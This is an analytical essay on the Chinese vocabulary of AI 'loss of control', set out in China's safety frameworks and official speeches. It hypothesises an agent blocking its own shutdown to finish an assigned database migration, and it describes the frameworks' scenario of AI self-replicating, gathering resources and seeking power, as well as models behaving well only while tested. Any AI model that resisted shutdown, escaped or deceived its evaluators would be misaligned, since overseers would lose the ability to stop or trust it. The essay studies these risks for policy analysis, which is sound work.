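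A company that puts R1-0528 into a public chatbot in China will probably need a security assessment, much of it about the chatbot's output. If a private biology laboratory instead downloads the model, removes its safeguards and uses it internally, Article 2 appears to exempt the laboratory from the Interim Measures altogether, although other Chinese laws might still apply. Tse and colleagues worry more about the laboratory, because the developer can't see what it is doing or withdraw the model.

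A model can also stop counting as frontier while still counting as large. R1-0528 has 685 billion parameters, so it should remain a large model. By late 2026 it was well behind the best systems and would probably not count as frontier under a definition that moves with them, although it was no less capable than before and people could still download it.

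## What does "loss of control" mean in ordinary Chinese, in politics and in engineering?

Chinese writers use shikong (失控) for many things unrelated to AI. On 17 August 2026 a man drove a small off-road vehicle into people near an underground car park in Jinping county, in the south-western province of Guizhou. In a notice reported by Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, the police attributed the injuries to the vehicle being out of control (车辆失控). They also said they had the driver under control (被公安机关控制), meaning that they had detained him.

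The phrase "vehicle out of control" doesn't specify what went wrong. The Jinping police ruled out drink and drugs but gave no cause. In Chongqing that March, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, police also used the phrase for a car that hit three pedestrians. They suspected that the driver, who died soon afterwards, had suddenly fallen ill before the crash and could no longer steer, so there may have been nothing wrong with the car.

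Shikong can also describe something that never had a driver, such as an epidemic. On 16 November 2026 Xinhua reported the head of Africa's disease-control agency as saying that the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo was still in a state of shikong (仍处于失控状态), six months after the country had declared it. More than 80% of newly found patients had not been on the lists of known contacts, and over 65% of deaths had occurred outside medical facilities. Health workers often couldn't see where the virus was spreading, so they could do little to stop it. An outbreak can evidently be out of control while the response to it improves, since on the same day the World Health Organization reported hard-won progress, including a rise in the number of testing laboratories from two to more than 20.

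The outbreak had killed 5,505 people by 12 November, while none of the injuries in Jinping was life-threatening. The same word describes both events, so readers need the details to tell how serious each one was.

Engineers have given shikong a stricter meaning. MIIT's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements*, the draft of China's safety standard for electric-car batteries, defines re shikong (热失控, "thermal runaway") as an uncontrollable rise in a battery's temperature caused by a heat-releasing chain reaction in a cell. It uses a separate term, "thermal event" (热事件), for a temperature well above the manufacturer's maximum. A battery can therefore be well above its maximum temperature without being out of control in this sense.

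The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. A standards official told China Automotive News that one of its tests examines how well a battery system protects against thermal runaway in a single cell. The system must not catch fire or explode. The test starts from loss of control in one cell and checks whether the rest of the battery can contain it, so an engineer can plan for shikong without expecting a disaster.

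Authorities also try to control crowds. Zhang (2026) reports in *China tightens nationwide safety controls following chemical plant explosion* that in February 2026 China's emergency ministry called for stronger "crowd-control measures" at tourist attractions and large public events. Zhang was writing in English, so the ministry's Chinese phrase may not have contained the usual word for control.

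### Steering, containing and detaining

The usual Chinese word for "control" is kongzhi (控制). A glossary entry on shikong (失控, "loss of control") from CISS at Tsinghua University explains kongzhi as steering, dominating or mastering something so that it does not go beyond its limits (使不超出范围). The limits could be the edges of a traffic lane, a range of temperatures or a list of permitted topics.

Kongzhi can mean containing or holding something as well as steering it. In August 2026 the financial news outlet Yicai reported that the head of the World Health Organization had said the Ebola outbreak was far from under control (远未得到控制), meaning that nobody had contained it. In Chinese, police who have a driver "under control" have him in custody, which is a stronger meaning than the English phrase normally has.

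The controller need not be a person, either. The battery standard's "battery control unit" (电池控制单元) is an electronic device that manages the battery's electrical and thermal state and communicates with other controllers in the car. Software that supervised an AI system could perform kongzhi in the same sense. The official formula about keeping AI under human control has to include the word "human" because kongzhi alone doesn't imply a human controller.

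The battery standard describes the rise in temperature during thermal runaway as 不可控 ("uncontrollable"), the negative of kekong. There the word describes a chemical process, whereas policy documents more often use kekong to demand that somebody be able to manage something.

### Li Qiang's definition

Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the glossary entry. Li dated it 28 December 2025, and CISS posted it online on 20 January 2026. According to the English text, Chinese literature has "no established definition" of loss of control for AI. The Chinese text contains the stronger claim that no such definition exists yet (尚不存在).

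The English wording is safer, because the stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry. Li also quotes a white paper on AI agents that explains "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) as an agent leaving its preset track, with unpredictable physical consequences. That looks a lot like a definition, even if few people have adopted it.

Li's own definition builds on the ordinary meaning of the word and on Framework 2.0's description of AI that escapes human control. Under it, an AI system is out of control if it cannot operate according to the goals humans intended (不能按照人类预期的目标运行), or if humans cannot exercise effective supervision and intervention (有效监督和干预) over its operation. A car with failed brakes roughly parallels the first condition, and the driver who fell ill in Chongqing the second.

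The "or" means that meeting either condition is enough. The first covers ordinary malfunctions. A translation program that turns a restaurant menu into nonsense isn't doing what anyone intended, so it counts as out of control, even though the diner can close it. This is far broader than the definition by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that people be unable to regain control easily. It is also broader than the battery engineers' usage, because they have a milder term, "thermal event", for a system that has only left its normal range, and Li has no equivalent.

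Li's definition of loss of control is probably broad enough to include a single mistake, because Li writes that loss of control usually appears as abnormal operations or behaviour and sets no minimum for how abnormal or lasting these must be. The Chinese wording might allow a narrower reading. Li's English has "fails to operate", which could describe a single mistake, while 不能 means "cannot" and could suggest a lasting inability. A program that got one menu wrong would then fall outside the definition.

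Li also suggests adapting two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group or particular people, with an AI system in place of the group or people. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" concerns particular acts and requires proof that the state directly ordered them.

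The overall test transfers fairly well, because companies train and equip their models and plan what they are for. The effective test doesn't transfer well, because people use agents to avoid having to order every step. By this test, they would lack effective control over most of what an agent does, including the parts they are happy with. The test is also about who gave an order, whereas Li's second branch is about whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

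### A van, a chatbot and an agent

On 22 June 2026 a driverless delivery van in Qingdao ran into the back of a Tesla waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into a small truck. The Tesla's driver injured his head. The van's operator accepted full responsibility, according to a commentary from Guangming Online, a state news site.

The crash satisfies Li's first branch, since nobody intended the van to ram a stationary car. The second branch is harder to apply, because it depends on whether a remote supervisor could have braked in time. Li doesn't define "effective" intervention, so a few seconds in which nobody could do anything might count as loss of control or might not. A national traffic-safety standard that took effect on 1 July calls for such vehicles to record at least the 90 seconds before an accident, including any remote commands, as the Jiangxi legal newspaper Xin Fazhi Bao reported.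 Investigators could then at least find out whether anyone had tried to intervene. (The standard is only a recommendation, and the same newspaper found that police weren't sure whether a person watching a van on a screen counted as its driver.)

The Guangming commentary asked for clearer laws and better technical standards. Beijing Youth Daily concentrated on insurance, complaining that the operator had only 3 million yuan of general liability cover, although Qingdao required 5 million yuan of special cover, and that local regulators had checked only paperwork. Neither article calls the crash shikong. Two articles are a tiny sample, but they suggest that Li's definition includes accidents that Chinese journalists would describe in less dramatic terms.

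In Xi'an on 31 August, as children were leaving school, another driverless van signalled, drove the wrong way along a road and blocked a bus. By the next day its operator had switched it off for adjustment and tentatively blamed the route settings, according to The Beijing News. If the settings were at fault, the van may have followed its instructions exactly, and the mistake would have been a human one. The incident probably still counts under Li's first branch, which refers to the goals that humans intended, because presumably nobody intended the van to block a bus. The second branch probably doesn't apply, unless the operator struggled to switch the van off.

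Suppose instead that a chatbot produces content that Chinese law bans. Whether this falls under Li's first branch depends on whose intentions count. A user who coaxed the content out of the chatbot got what he intended, while the developer and the regulator did not. Li doesn't settle the question, but one countermeasure in the entry, a passage on guardrails from Framework 2.0, concerns output that does not match expectations (不符合预期) and the "controllability" of generated content. The definition uses the same word, yuqi (预期), for "intended". Banned content therefore probably falls under the first branch, at least when the developer tried to prevent it.

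The company can still add a filter or take the chatbot offline, so the second branch doesn't apply. That changes if the company has released the model for anyone to download, because it can no longer supervise the copies. Each person who runs a copy can still switch it off, but Li refers only to "humans", as if they were all in the same position.

An agent that resists being shut down is closer to what many English-speaking readers imagine when they hear "loss of control". If it succeeds, the second branch clearly applies, but it is doubtful whether the first does. For example, a company might tell an agent to finish moving a database, whatever happens, and the agent might block the off switch because a shutdown would leave the job unfinished. The agent is still pursuing the goal that the company gave it. Arguably the company also wanted it to stop when told, and a court might agree, but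 this isn't obvious under a definition that refers only to goals. The second branch is therefore essential, even though the first covers far more incidents.

If the agent tries to resist and an engineer shuts it down anyway, people have kept the power to intervene. At most the first branch applies, so the failed attempt falls in the same category as the badly routed van in Xi'an. This grouping is awkward because an agent that has tried to stay switched on is much more worrying than a van on the wrong side of the road.

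Li lists one kind of shikong that fits neither branch well, also taken from Framework 2.0: loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (核生化导武器知识、能力失控). A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may be doing exactly what its user wants, and someone may be able to switch it off within seconds. Here the knowledge is out of control, rather than the model. This could lead to mass death even if no AI escapes human control, whereas the menu translator meets the definition without harming anyone.

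### Two kinds of "controllable" in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. The official readout uses kekong twice, in quite different senses. It has at least two English translations: CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese alongside, and CSET's version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

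Kekong ("controllable") first appears in a paragraph about research, where Xi Jinping calls for a concentrated effort on core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software, and for a foundational hardware and software system that is self-reliant and controllable (自主可控). Here "controllable" means that China, rather than a foreign supplier, must be able to control the hardware and software.

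An English reader could easily miss this. CSIS uses "autonomous, controllable, and coordinated", and CSET uses "autonomously controllable". The wording could suggest AI that acts by itself, as in CSET's translation about the Wuhan platform. CSET prints the Chinese characters beside the phrase, which helps readers who know Chinese.

CSET's translation also omits a sentence that would help its readers. Shortly beforehand in the Chinese text, Xi says that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies (还存在短板弱项), which explains why he wants a self-reliant system. CSIS translates this sentence. CSET probably left it out by accident, since its version includes the sentences on either side.

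The second kekong comes three paragraphs later and describes AI itself. Xi has just said that AI brings risks nobody has faced before. He wants laws, ethical standards and a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

A country could have either kind of control without the other. If a Chinese hospital used an American model that reliably followed instructions and ran on American chips, its AI would be controllable in the second sense but not the first. A Chinese model on Chinese chips that failed to follow instructions would be controllable only in the first sense. Progress towards self-reliance is therefore not evidence of progress on safety, although a government might reasonably feel that it can supervise domestic suppliers more easily than foreign ones.

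The second sense is clearer than the first about what needs controlling but vaguer about the danger. The readout doesn't use the word shikong, name the risks or specify who should control AI. Monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response would be as useful against a wave of deepfake fraud as against an AI that people could no longer stop. The passage is therefore good evidence that the leadership wants AI to stay manageable, but only weak evidence that the leadership had a catastrophe in mind.

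The readout also contains a third kind of control, which a search for kekong would miss. Xi says China must firmly grasp the initiative in developing and governing AI (牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权). Zhangwo (掌握, "grasp" or "master") is one of the three verbs Li uses to explain kongzhi. Here, China is supposed to grasp the direction of a whole field, including the rules other countries will follow.

### Control of information

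In Chinese politics, control also includes the state's power over what people can read and share. The Communist Party has expanded its control of information under Xi because it sees this as a way to prevent unrest, according to the Associated Press (2025). The agency gives the example of another car accident, in June 2025, when a driver hit children near a primary school on the edge of Beijing. The police issued a four-sentence statement that blamed "improper operation" and did not mention the school, and photographs of the scene disappeared from the Chinese internet.

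Two months earlier, a car had driven into a crowd outside a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China. Posts on X claimed that more than ten people had died, which the government had not confirmed two days later. Deutsche Welle reported in Chinese that the search engine Baidu returned nothing about the incident. The article mentions suspicions that officials had "blocked the news" (封鎖消息) and doesn't use kongzhi for this. "Information control" is a natural phrase in English, but a search of Chinese texts for kongzhi would miss at least some of the discussion of it.

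The word shikong can also help the authorities calm people. In November 2024 a driver killed 35 people by driving into a crowd in the southern city of Zhuhai, so Chinese readers who hear that a car has hit pedestrians may well wonder whether it was an attack. Calling the vehicle out of control suggests an accident. The police in Jinping used the phrase while they were still investigating, and it may have been accurate.

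Officials may also see news as out of control. Li describes loss of control in general as a state in which people can no longer manage something properly, or it no longer develops as expected. A story that spreads faster than censors can delete it fits that description. So would a chatbot that gave millions of people an accurate account of what happened in Jinhua, even if it worked as its designers had planned. This fear probably influenced the rules on services with "social mobilisation capability". A Chinese regulator who asks for controllable AI may be worried that the system will give people accurate information.

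### What the neighbouring words reveal

The characters directly before shikong or kekong often determine the meaning. After 热 ("heat"), shikong is a term from battery engineering, and after 车辆 ("vehicle") it is a term from traffic policing. After 自主, kekong nearly always concerns dependence on foreigners, especially if chips, software or "core technologies" are mentioned nearby. Anyone counting these words to measure concern about AI should first remove such phrases.

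Another clue to the meaning is who is supposed to have control. If the text names humans (人类) as a whole, the writer is probably thinking about AI systems in general. If it names a company or a regulator, the writer probably means the management of a particular product. If the text is about controlling "generated content", the concern is normally what a chatbot might say. This can include instructions for making a weapon, but is more often something much milder.

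Even "AI out of control" (人工智能失控) is ambiguous, since Li's definition covers both a van that hits a car and a system that nobody can switch off. The proposed remedy is often a better guide than the word to which kind of failure a writer means. The newspaper that wanted the van's operator to buy more insurance assumed that there would still be a company to pay the premium, a court to assign blame and a driver to compensate. A writer who wants to limit what a system can do before anyone builds it, or who wants governments to agree on how to stop one, is probably worried about a failure that people could not undo.

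## How do China's AI safety frameworks describe AI escaping human control?

Both versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework contain a sentence about an AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and challenges people for control. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), this scenario is the last of 26 risks. Framework 2.0 was released at a cybersecurity forum in Kunming on 15 September 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). It keeps most of the sentence, adds a more dramatic heading and, elsewhere, includes a new principle about the survival of humanity.

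### The sentence in both versions

The table sets the official English of Framework 1.0 beside the Chinese and English of Framework 2.0, as CISS quotes them.

| | Framework 1.0, English | Framework 2.0, Chinese | Framework 2.0, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" | “自我意识”觉醒、脱离人类控制 | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" |
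| Starting point | "fast development of AI technologies" | 突发的、超预期的智能化水平“跃迁” | "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" |
| Resources | "autonomously acquiring external resources" | 自主获取外部资源 | "autonomously acquire external resources" |
| Copying | "conducting self-replication" | 自我复制 | "replicate itself" |
| Self-awareness | "become self-aware" | 产生自我意识 | "develop self-awareness" |
| Power | "seeking for external power" | 寻求外部权力 | "seek external power" |
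| Control | "attempting to seize control from humans" | 谋求与人类争夺控制权 | "competing with humanity for control" |

The 2024 version already included everything from the resources to the contest for control. The later version adds the sudden leap and makes self-awareness prominent in the heading. Smaller differences between the English columns, such as "seize" versus "competing", may come from the translators.

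The Chinese heading in version 2.0 uses the narrower phrase "escape from human control" (脱离人类控制), which the English version translates as "loss of human control". Neither the heading nor the sentence contains shikong, so a search for that word in the Chinese text will miss the only passage that describes an AI escaping human control.

The sentence has also moved to a different category. In Framework 1.0 it comes under "ethical risks", after entries on discrimination and on changing views of employment, fertility and education. Framework 2.0 adds a category of "derivative" risks, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists self-awareness among the derivative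 risks, though it wrongly attributes that category to 1.0. The placement is odd because a model could in principle escape from a laboratory before anyone had used it, whereas job losses come from widespread use.

### From a leap to a contest for control

The sentence in Framework 2.0 opens with "in the future" and 不排除 ("does not rule out"), so it presents the scenario only as a possibility. Framework 2.0 doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is or when it might happen.

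Framework 2.0 puts its word for the leap, yueqian (跃迁), in quotation marks. Physicists use the same word for an electron's jump between energy levels. Framework 1.0 mentioned only fast development. A leap may not give regulators the warning that gradual progress does, so a regulator who took it seriously would want each new system tested before anyone relied on it, even inside the company that built it. But an AI could also gain the abilities Framework 2.0 mentions one at a time, over several releases, while its operators got used to them. Framework 2.0 arguably describes a narrower danger than 1.0 did, because it starts with an unexpected leap.

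The AI acquires the resources, which could be computing power, money or passwords, "on its own" (自主, zizhu). An agent whose job is to rent servers also does this, with its owner's permission. The clause is alarming only if the AI acts without permission, but the Chinese text does not state that condition.

Self-replication is the most concrete step toward escaping human control. A model is a set of files, so it can copy itself if it has access to those files and somewhere to store the copy. After that, shutting down the original does not stop the system. Laboratories can test for this ability, as the Shanghai AI Lab did in 2025.

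The word for the power that the AI seeks is quanli (权力), which normally means authority over people or institutions. Chinese has other words for electrical power and ability. "External" presumably means that the authority lies outside the system. An AI that blackmailed an official would be seeking quanli, but one that quietly rented more servers would be gathering resources without obviously seeking quanli.

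Kongzhiquan (控制权), the "control" that AI and humans would contend for, also appears in business news about who controls a company. The sentence describes only the risk that AI will seek (谋求) to contend for control, and doesn't describe who wins or mention any deaths. The outcome would be catastrophic if the AI won for good, but perhaps nobody would be hurt if it failed.

The Chinese text mostly joins these steps with commas, making it closer to a list, while the English translations specify more about how the steps are related. In the English version that CISS prints, the leap enables AI to gather resources, copy itself and become self-aware, and this in turn "could drive AI" to seek power. China Daily's translation puts the middle steps between dashes, as if the leap consisted of them. Someone who read only the English versions could come away with two different theories of how AI gets out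 of control.

### The trouble with self-awareness

The mention of self-awareness weakens the sentence's technical credibility the most. Engineers can check whether a program has rented a server or copied its files, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious. The scenario doesn't require consciousness either. Computer viruses copy themselves to other machines without being conscious, and an AI program might do the same because it helped finish a task.

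The Chinese term, ziwo yishi (自我意识), could mean only that a model has accurate information about itself, for example that it is an AI and that somebody is testing it. Researchers can study that, and it matters for control because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. But the heading in 2.0 refers to an "awakening" (觉醒, juexing), which suggests a mind coming to life. Ziwo yishi is in quotation marks in the heading, perhaps to show that it is meant loosely, but not in the sentence. The English heading omits the quotation marks and uses the milder word "emergence".

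This wording lets sceptics dismiss the whole scenario if they agree with the law professor Ye Liangfang that machines will never be conscious.

Most of the steps could happen without self-awareness, and the Chinese grammar doesn't make the later ones depend on it. The word "drive" in the English version makes it easier to misread them as depending on it.

Specialists who work with the passage tend to leave out self-awareness. Li Qiang's definition of loss of control in the CISS glossary draws on this sentence but mentions only human goals, supervision and intervention. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses loss of human control over advanced AI without mentioning self-awareness. China Daily, however, put self-awareness first when it summarised the passage. Readers may therefore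 think the passage describes an engineering problem or science fiction, depending on which account they read.

The sentence is a rough list of warning signs, most of them sensible. It would be more useful to an engineer if it replaced self-awareness with a measurable ability, such as recognising a test or resisting a shutdown.

### A principle about human survival

Framework 2.0 adds one principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控, kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong). It calls for basic rules on trustworthy AI that cover technical safeguards, value alignment (价值对齐) and joint governance. Under the principle, AI development should be safe, reliable and controllable, and AI should always remain under human control. Xi used the same three adjectives at the Politburo session that April.

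The principles of Framework 2.0 state that China should strictly guard against 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 (loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development). The principles of Framework 1.0 have no equivalent. They commit to timely measures against risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe individuals' rights, and they mention humanity only as something AI should benefit.

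At least part of the phrase must refer to catastrophic risk, because ordinary risks don't threaten humanity's "survival" (生存, shengcun). "Development" (发展, fazhan) softens the phrase a little, since a long economic slump could threaten development too.

The principle may mean that every loss of control threatens humanity, or it may single out only the cases that do. The Chinese allows both readings, but a measure elsewhere in the framework supports the second. It calls for monitoring and emergency response to keep "AI loss-of-control incidents" (人工智能失控事件) from happening and growing (发生和扩大). An incident that can grow presumably starts small. If shikong includes small incidents, the principle's catastrophic meaning comes mainly from the phrase about survival rather than from the word shikong.

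English readers could miss the connection between these passages. In the version CISS prints, the loss-of-control risks in the principle become "uncontrolled risks", which could be any risks that nobody has dealt with. The incidents become ones "where AI loses control", which suggests that the AI had control in the first place.

"Value alignment" is ambiguous in both Chinese and English. Safety researchers generally use it to mean getting AI to pursue what people want, but Chinese testers also check whether models comply with official values. The principle doesn't specify whose values.

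The framework goes only slightly beyond principles. Sheehan and Singer point to an appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. It calls for a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and one-click control, which would let an operator halt a system immediately.

Framework 1.0 offered much less against this risk. Its measures for ethical risks as a group were to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas with emergency controls. A separate provision called for developers to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold. This came closer to a rule about the most capable models than most Chinese texts of the time did, but the framework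 didn't set the threshold.

A one-click control should work on an AI that runs only on its operator's machines. It would not stop copies the AI had made elsewhere, although the drafters' scenario includes self-replication. It also would not stop copies of an open model that strangers have downloaded. Framework 2.0 discusses open models at more length than 1.0 did and mentions that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". But the remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, which they reasonably call unsatisfying, is only a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

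### When weapons knowledge gets out of control

Framework 2.0 also uses shikong for the spread of weapons knowledge, a risk that does not involve an AI escaping human control and fits neither branch of Li's definition.

In this scenario, developers train an AI on broad data that includes the basic theory behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The AI may also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up documents while composing an answer. Extremists or terrorists use it to learn how to design, make and use these weapons, and the existing system of controls (现有管控体系) stops working. Those controls are presumably the laws, export rules and secrecy that keep most people from getting such knowledge.

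The English version of Framework 1.0 called much the same danger "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, obtain and use these weapons. The entry also covered cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. The English version uses "loss of control" in a different entry, about AI in areas such as self-driving and medical diagnosis. That entry lists it alongside interruptions and poor performance, as a kind of malfunction caused by improper use or outside attacks.

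So the English term moved from faulty machines in one version to weapons knowledge and runaway AI in the next.

The weapons entry in Framework 2.0 explains the danger better than the one in 1.0 did. Sheehan and Singer consider it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that a modern AI inevitably absorbs knowledge with military uses during training. That seems fair, but the entry also exposes a gap in one remedy they quote, excluding sensitive data about these weapons from training. A system that can look up documents can find what its developers kept out of its training. The remedy also appears almost word for word in Framework 1.0, so it is older than their account suggests.

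(The English text in the CISS glossary has an unfortunate slip here. The Chinese warns of what will happen if people cannot manage the risk effectively, 如不能有效管控. The English has "Without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite.)

Framework 2.0 covers both weapons misuse and runaway AI in a measure on building agreement about how to respond to AI loss-of-control risks (人工智能失控风险). Much of the measure concerns how people use AI. It would tighten the management of end uses and set requirements for using AI in fields related to weapons of mass destruction, to prevent abuse (滥用). Framework 1.0 had a similar provision on end uses, but under a heading about classifying AI applications. The 2.0 measure also has developers regularly test whether a model could bring a risk of "technical loss of control" (技术失控), which sounds like a concern about the model's own behaviour. The English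 text strengthens this by saying developers "will be required" to test, although the Chinese has no word for a requirement here.

Grouping the two dangers makes some sense, since either could kill on a mass scale. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert explainer of 2.0, also groups them. In the passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, his examples of existential risk are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. But the two dangers call for different defences. Checking who a customer is may stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. A Chinese official could therefore keep a promise to prevent shikong, in one of the framework's senses of the word, without working on runaway AI.

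### What Carnegie and Wang Yingchun made of it

Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 shows growing attention to large-scale risks among the people who advise Beijing on AI. But Sheehan and Singer expect political control of content to remain the main force behind China's binding AI rules. They also think that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

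Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, and their argument depends partly on this. If it were mainly for foreigners, its warnings could be diplomacy. Some evidence suggests a foreign audience, since both versions came with an official English translation and version 1.0 was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But version 1.0 also led to standards in China, and the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week.

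That argument is convincing for the document as a whole but weaker for the escape sentence, because a long technical document for Chinese ministries could still contain a few lines written for foreign readers. The circuit breakers and the final say for humans are better evidence of domestic purpose, since they give Chinese developers something to build.

The standards that followed Framework 1.0 also address ordinary risks more than catastrophic ones. TC260 published a draft plan for a standards system in January 2025, four months after the framework. The finished standards in force that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content. This shows that the framework can quickly lead to real rules, but it doesn't show that the passages on human survival will do so.

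Sheehan and Singer also suggest that the Party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". This is an inference, since the Party could lose control of an AI that other people still controlled, but it helps explain why a government preoccupied with political control might take runaway AI seriously before foreign safety researchers persuaded it to.

Wang Yingchun's commentary on the regulator's website tied the framework to humanity's long-term survival. According to China Daily, Wang also called the revision of Framework 1.0 a "major leap" and drew attention to its new principle on loss of control. That description is defensible for the principle and the circuit breakers, but not for the escape scenario, because Framework 1.0 already contained nearly every step of it.

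Hong and Wang know the field and agree in their readings, but a regulator is unlikely to publish a commentary that calls its new framework a minor update.

### How much of the framework, and how binding

Neither version is a law. The Cyberspace Administration calls 2.0 a "technical document" in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translates. China's national computer emergency response centre organised research institutes and companies to write it under the regulator's guidance, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. The framework does not legally require companies to follow its advice on circuit breakers, though a later standard or regulation could.

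The passages on AI escaping human control are short. In the English text of Framework 1.0, the heading and sentence on escape make up about 0.8% of the characters. Escape is one of 26 entries in the list of risks, or just under 4%. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0, so escape's share of the list has hardly changed. Escape and the weapons risk together make up about 7% of the 2.0 list. The sentence on escape has about 70 Chinese characters, roughly half as many as the description of the weapons risk.

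These figures leave out the new principle, the appendix and the measures on loss of control, which together are a bigger change than anything in the list of risks. They also don't show how serious the drafters considered each risk, because faulty data labelling and the end of human control each get one entry. But Sheehan and Singer also find more in 2.0 on open models and jobs, so the new material on catastrophe doesn't mean that it had become the framework's main subject.

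Framework 2.0 introduces a way of ranking risks. According to SESEC, it has five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use an AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Intelligence is relevant to escape, but the other two criteria may not be. An unreleased model in a laboratory has no customers or field of application, so it could score low on both even if it is the most likely to surprise its developers. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the ranking. The title SESEC gives for the standard refers to grading AI "application", which suggests that the standard could have the same weakness.

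On 22 September 2025, TC260 also issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They classify and grade security incidents but, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, don't explicitly address frontier risks.

### Version 3.0

TC260 has since produced a third version, Framework 3.0, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* analysed on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator was flagging risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. The headline listed the two separately, whereas Framework 2.0 had put biological weapons knowledge under shikong (loss of control).

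Framework 2.0 shows official thinking as of September 2025. Its sentence on self-awareness may not reflect China's current position if version 3.0 dropped it. The passage would be less vivid but more useful if it no longer mentioned AI "awakening" and still covered AI copying itself and acquiring resources. Two other points to check in version 3.0 are whether weapons knowledge still comes under shikong ("loss of control") and whether developers now have to test for loss of control.

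## What do Chinese leaders mean by keeping AI "under human control"?

The official phrase is 始终处于人类控制之下 (shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "always under human control". It appears in a set of ethical norms from 2021, a diplomatic initiative from 2023 and a speech by Xi Jinping in July 2026. In all three, it follows 确保人工智能, "ensure that AI is". Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase in its principle on loss of control. The surrounding sentences differ a good deal, though, and they determine what "control" means in each text.

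### Users in 2021, developers in 2023

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (新一代人工智能伦理规范, xin yidai rengong zhineng lunli guifan). Under its item on making AI controllable and trustworthy (可控可信), people should be able to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权), choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and stop an AI system at any time (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). The item ends with the "under human control" formula.

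Most of these are consumer rights. They would help a bank customer who wants to speak to a person, or a shopper who is tired of a recommendation system. The norms came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and the danger they mainly address is a service that people can't refuse. (Zizhu here describes people, not supply chains or machines.)

The right to stop a system goes further, because it would matter just as much if an AI began to act against its operators. But the norms give this right to "humans" without saying which ones. A patient who dislikes a hospital's diagnostic software presumably can't switch it off for everyone else. The drafters probably meant that users can stop using a system and that its operator can shut it down.

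Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议, quanqiu rengong zhineng zhili changyi) in October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls on developers (研发主体) to keep AI under human control. The same sentence calls on them to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, and build technology that others can audit, supervise, trace and trust (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖).

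Control in this sentence looks much like good product management. If a lender's AI turns down a loan, somebody should be able to find out why and who is responsible. Being able to trace decisions is useful, but mostly after something has gone wrong. For example, tracing an AI agent's actions would show investigators how it had copied itself to another company's servers, but it would not remove the copy. Predictability is more relevant to that danger, because operators can prepare for behaviour they expect. The user's right to leave, which was central in 2021, is missing from the sentence.

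The initiative also calls for developing countries to have a greater say in governing AI. So the phrase "under human control" was part of China's bid for influence abroad from its first major diplomatic use, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

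Mass death is at stake in this understanding, unlike in the texts of 2021 and 2023, but its scope is very narrow. It covers a decision rather than an AI system, and the humans in question are presumably the few people with authority to order a launch. Both governments could keep to it while letting AI do nearly everything that comes before the order. For example, if an AI early-warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and left a president a few minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, as agreed, but would base it on a false warning.

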